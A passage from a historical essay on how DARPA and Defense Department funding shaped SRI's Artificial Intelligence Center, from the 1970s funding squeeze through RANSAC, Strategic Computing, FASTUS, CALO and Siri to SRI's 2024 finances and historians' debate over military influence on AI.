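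In his book, Nilsson describes DARPA's refusal of a robot in 1972, but he also writes that managers cushioned the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s by emphasizing applications. Both can be true if the managers protected budgets better than they protected particular projects. SRI lost its robot but kept DARPA's money by turning to equipment repair. By 1975 a plausible application was no longer enough, because Heilmeier wanted a military customer who would use the result.

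### Why SRI lost more than the universities

The same law and directors governed DARPA's funding of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The National Research Council reports that DARPA's AI funding for the three universities "did not cease or even diminish much," although it gives no yearly figures. Feigenbaum remembered the Heilmeier years as rough, but recalled small budget cuts at most.

One likely reason is that SRI had put so much of its effort into one robot. Stanford also worked on robotics, but by 1965 ARPA was funding five major AI team projects there, so losing one would have done less damage. Feigenbaum also had another large sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, which over the years gave his work more money than ARPA did.

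The universities also had more freedom in how they used their funding. Feigenbaum said that if he decided halfway through a year that machine learning had become the most interesting problem, ARPA would not object. SRI was a contractor, so when its main subject lost favor, it had to find another that a client would buy. Because the universities trained graduate students, ARPA had a reason to support them whatever happened to a particular machine. These differences could explain why DARPA treated SRI differently, though they don't prove it. The Mansfield Amendment can't explain the unequal result because it applied to everyone.

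A general collapse of AI doesn't explain the squeeze well either. Many accounts describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter," a period when money and confidence disappeared. Haigh tested this against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM itself grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

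These figures measure interest in the field, not DARPA's spending. Someone could join SIGART without working in AI, and most members were not seeking contracts to build robots. Haigh accepts that any slowdown at DARPA would have hit the few elite laboratories hardest, and SRI was one of them. In 1977, SRI was still one of the four institutions that dominated the program of the main international AI conference, along with MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

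## The AI Center as a defense contractor since 1980

Nils Nilsson directed the AI Center from 1980 to 1984. He insisted that it do basic research, although the Defense Department still paid for most of its work. George Heilmeier's demand in 1975 for a military customer had made that combination look unlikely. The Center could do basic research with military funding partly because some military tasks, such as mapmaking, needed methods that nobody had invented yet.

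### A general method from a mapmaking problem

One such method was RANSAC (random sample consensus), which SRI's *Artificial Intelligence Center* lists among the Center's main contributions. Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published it in 1981 with DARPA's support. They wanted to work out where a camera was when it took an aerial photograph, by matching landmarks in the picture to known positions on the ground. Programs that pick out landmarks sometimes make large errors, and one bad match can spoil a method that fits all the data at once.

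RANSAC instead starts with as little data as possible. To fit a line to scattered points, for example, the program picks two points at random, draws the line through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. It repeats this with new pairs, keeps the line with the most support, and then fits a final line to the supporting points alone. If a fraction *w* of the points are good and each try needs *n* points, the chance that at least one of *k* tries uses only good points is:

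*P = 1 − (1 − wⁿ)ᵏ*

When half the points are bad, drawing 16 random pairs to fit a line gives about a 99 percent chance that at least one pair has two good points. The procedure doesn't depend on aerial photographs, and programmers still use it to match images of all kinds. DARPA had paid for better mapmaking, and SRI's researchers met that need with basic research.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) lists four aims: to advance machine intelligence and fast computers together, move university research into the defense industry, train more researchers, and supply the field with networks, chips and specialized machines. The applications DARPA chose were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land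 vehicle for the Army, and a battle management system for the Navy.

These applications gave AI the military customers that Heilmeier had wanted, but they also required fundamental advances. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that even the program's veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements.

Federal spending on AI research rose quickly. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, separate Strategic Computing from the rest:

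| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73.0 |
| Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 115.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274.0 |

Applied research grew from 58 to 69 percent of the total, largely because the government budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied. The National Research Council cautions that such labels are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. Funding for basic research almost doubled, but the Defense Department's share of it fell from 73 to 59 percent as civilian agencies provided more of the money. A laboratory that wanted to do basic research therefore had more money to compete for in 1988 than in 1984, and more reason to seek it from civilian agencies.

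SRI had new competitors for funding for applied work. About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 prime contractors for software or AI were established defense companies.

SRI's best-documented work in the program was on speech recognition, which DARPA began funding on a large scale again in 1984. The speech program of the 1970s had ended with an argument over how to judge the results. This time DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Every year the laboratories ran their systems on the same material, and the government compared the results. Successful techniques spread quickly. Critics thought the yearly comparisons discouraged unusual approaches and reflected DARPA's declining interest in basic research. SRI later spun off a speech company, Nuance Communications. The council credits the speech work to SRI as a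 whole, not to the AI Center.

The large military demonstrations did less well. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) says that the land vehicle and the pilot's assistant "did not succeed." The three men helped run DARPA's later AI programs, so they had some reason to contrast their work with earlier programs, but the National Research Council also found that contractors had trouble meeting the program's milestones. DARPA shifted its emphasis from AI to high-performance computing. The budget that funded its basic AI research, among other subjects, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

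Shared tests also changed the Center's research on written language. In the early 1990s DARPA supported a series of competitions in which programs read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form for each attack, with details such as the attackers, the victims and the weapon. SRI first entered a program designed to interpret each text in full. Its researchers then wrote FASTUS, which looked for names and short phrases, matched them against patterns for events such as bombings, and ignored almost everything else. FASTUS cut the time for a hundred reports from more than a day to minutes, and it did well in the competition. As with LADDER in the 1970s, a faster program with a less complete analysis of language suited the sponsor's task better.

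### CALO and Siri

In 2002 DARPA returned to the Shakey project's aim of combining many abilities in one system, with an initiative on what it called cognitive systems. Brachman, Gunning and Burke describe the design that the initiative's managers used as a guide. A system would have reactive processes for automatic responses, deliberative processes for planning and diagnosis, and reflective processes for examining its own reasoning. Learning would occur throughout the system rather than in a separate component.

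SRI led CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), the largest project in DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns program, which ran from 2003 to 2008. DARPA wanted software that could take over routine work for commanders and their staffs. The project's name recalls the Latin *calo*, a soldier's servant. SRI coordinated more than 300 researchers at about 25 universities and companies. Its first award was $22 million, and estimates of the total cost run to about $150 million.

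The researchers built and tested CALO as an office assistant because they could study office work every day and much of it resembles military staff work. CALO sorted e-mail and files by project, tracked tasks, scheduled meetings, took meeting notes and helped prepare briefings. It was meant to learn most of this from its user. If someone kept refusing early meetings, for instance, the scheduler would start to propose later ones. In yearly tests, evaluators compared a version that had learned from its users with one that had not. DARPA was paying for learning, and the comparison separated its effect from improvements programmers could have made by adding knowledge by hand.

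In an account of the Center's first 60 years, SRI (2026) describes CALO as a key component of what was then the largest AI project in US history. Whether that project was the largest depends on what counts as a project, because Strategic Computing put about $435 million into AI research between 1984 and 1988 alone, by the National Research Council's figures, but divided the money among many separate efforts.

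In 2007 SRI formed a company, Siri, to sell an assistant for mobile phones. Adam Cheyer, one of CALO's lead engineers, was a founder. Apple bought the company in 2010 and introduced Siri on the iPhone 4S the next year. Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that the DARPA program "produced" Siri, and SRI also presents it as CALO's commercial form. Both have an interest in the connection, though people and ideas did move from CALO to Siri. But Siri was a new product with a different purpose. CALO was supposed to learn one person's working life over months, whereas Siri answered short requests from anyone, such as finding a restaurant, by passing them to internet services. Siri relied on Nuance for speech recognition, so it also drew on SRI's earlier work for DARPA.

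SRI adapted one of CALO's learning methods for Command Post of the Future, software that Army officers used to share maps and plans. An officer could demonstrate a procedure once, and the program would turn it into a routine that others could run. Karen Myers, who worked on CALO's task management and on the Army version, has directed the AI Center since 2017.

### The Center and SRI's income in 2025 and 2026

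Myers is also a vice president in SRI's Information and Computing Sciences division, which Patrick Lincoln heads. SRI lists human language, software agents, computer perception, bioinformatics and machine learning among the Center's research areas. One aim of its machine learning research is to build systems that can learn from little data.

SRI's anniversary account features one DARPA project, Rubble to Rockets. The Center's researchers are combining large language models with older methods of symbolic reasoning to help engineers build new hardware from scavenged materials, such as aluminum and plastic. The account also describes work for architects and schools, so the Center does not present itself mainly as a defense laboratory. SRI is more direct about its military clients in *Innovating in*, a promotional page on defense and security. The page advertises SRI's part in SemaFor, a DARPA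 program on detecting manipulated media, but does not credit that work to the AI Center.

SRI International's *Reports on Consolidated Financial Statements and Federal Award Programs* shows that the institute had revenue of $437.6 million in 2024. Projects, most of them for the US government, brought in $404.8 million, and royalties brought in the other $32.8 million. Royalty income is unsteady, and fell from $39.0 million in 2022 to $4.5 million in 2023. SRI's net assets also fell by $18.2 million in 2023, according to that year's *Reports*.

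ProcurementExpress' *Audit 362490* (2025) lists the $287.0 million that SRI spent under federal awards in 2024. Awards with the Defense Department's code, which also cover some work for intelligence agencies, account for about $133 million, or 46 percent. Another $19.5 million went to classified contracts that name no agency. If the classified contracts were all for defense or intelligence, defense and intelligence work made up 53 percent of federal spending and roughly 35 percent of SRI's total revenue. The true share may be higher, because SRI leaves out "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract that the Pentagon often uses for research.

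The lines in SRI's accounts that name DARPA add up to about $28 million, a tenth of the federal total, though some DARPA money also reaches SRI through other agencies. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts and supplies for the armed forces, provided about as much. Much of SRI's defense income therefore has little to do with AI research. The accounts list awards by agency, not by laboratory, so the AI Center may depend on DARPA much more than SRI as a whole does.

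Earlier figures suggest that defense has been about half of SRI's government work for some time, while that work has shrunk. Washington Technology's *2016 Top 100* (2016) put SRI's 2015 revenue at $540 million and counted $180.6 million in government contracts, 53 percent of it for defense. The ranking defines contracts more narrowly than the audit does. SRI spent $424.2 million in federal awards in 2011, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Quality Control Review of the PricewaterhouseCoopers, LLP FY 2011 Single Audit* (2013). That is almost 50 percent more than in 2024, even before adjusting for inflation.

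### Who steered the research?

Historians disagree about what this kind of dependence did to AI. Thomas Haigh describes the main positions in his column for Communications of the ACM. Paul Edwards argues that ARPA drew AI into a Cold War effort to protect the United States behind a barrier of high technology, and that military concerns with command and control shaped Licklider's idea of interactive computing. Yarden Katz goes further, arguing that the field's changes of technique distract from its constant service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism.

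Haigh is inclined to see AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who used a little of the Pentagon's money to pursue their own obsessions. He points out that military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research money in the 1950s, so people who wanted an expensive computer had few other sources of funding. Minsky claimed that defense money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master."

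Shakey fits Haigh's view well, since the researchers described it to their sponsor as a step toward reconnaissance and to one another as a test bed. But Haigh and Agre draw their examples from MIT and Stanford. DARPA was less indulgent toward SRI, whose researchers turned to ships and aerial photographs after losing the robot and Computer-Based Consultant projects. Edwards's emphasis on command and control describes that period at SRI better than Haigh's view does, and it also fits CALO's origins as an assistant for commanders.

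Katz's claim is harder to test, because almost any useful method could count as service to the military. The continuity he describes certainly exists. The Rome Air Development Center, which administered Shakey's contract for ARPA, became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and in 2024 that laboratory was still administering a DARPA award to SRI. But military money often affected SRI's research by changing its techniques, as when researchers gave up interpreting whole texts and wrote FASTUS, so those changes are not a distraction from the money's effects.

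Nilsson claimed that the Center kept to an "internally conceived course" even though sponsors forced changes of direction. As a former head of the Center, he had good reason to describe its history as more than a list of contracts. His claim is fairly accurate about the Center's methods. Researchers worked on planning for Shakey, equipment repair and CALO, and each project built on earlier ideas. They also got a general result, RANSAC, from a narrow military task.

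It holds up less well for the kind of system they wanted to build. For most of the three decades after Shakey, the Center's large projects treated seeing, planning and acting separately. Brachman, Gunning and Burke argue that researchers tend to stay within their specialties unless a sponsor offers a big challenge and enough money to bring them together. At SRI that happened with CALO, when DARPA's managers again wanted an integrated system, though this one was an office assistant rather than a robot. SRI has little money of its own to pursue a different course. In 2024 it spent $7.6 million on internal research, less than 2 percent of its revenue.
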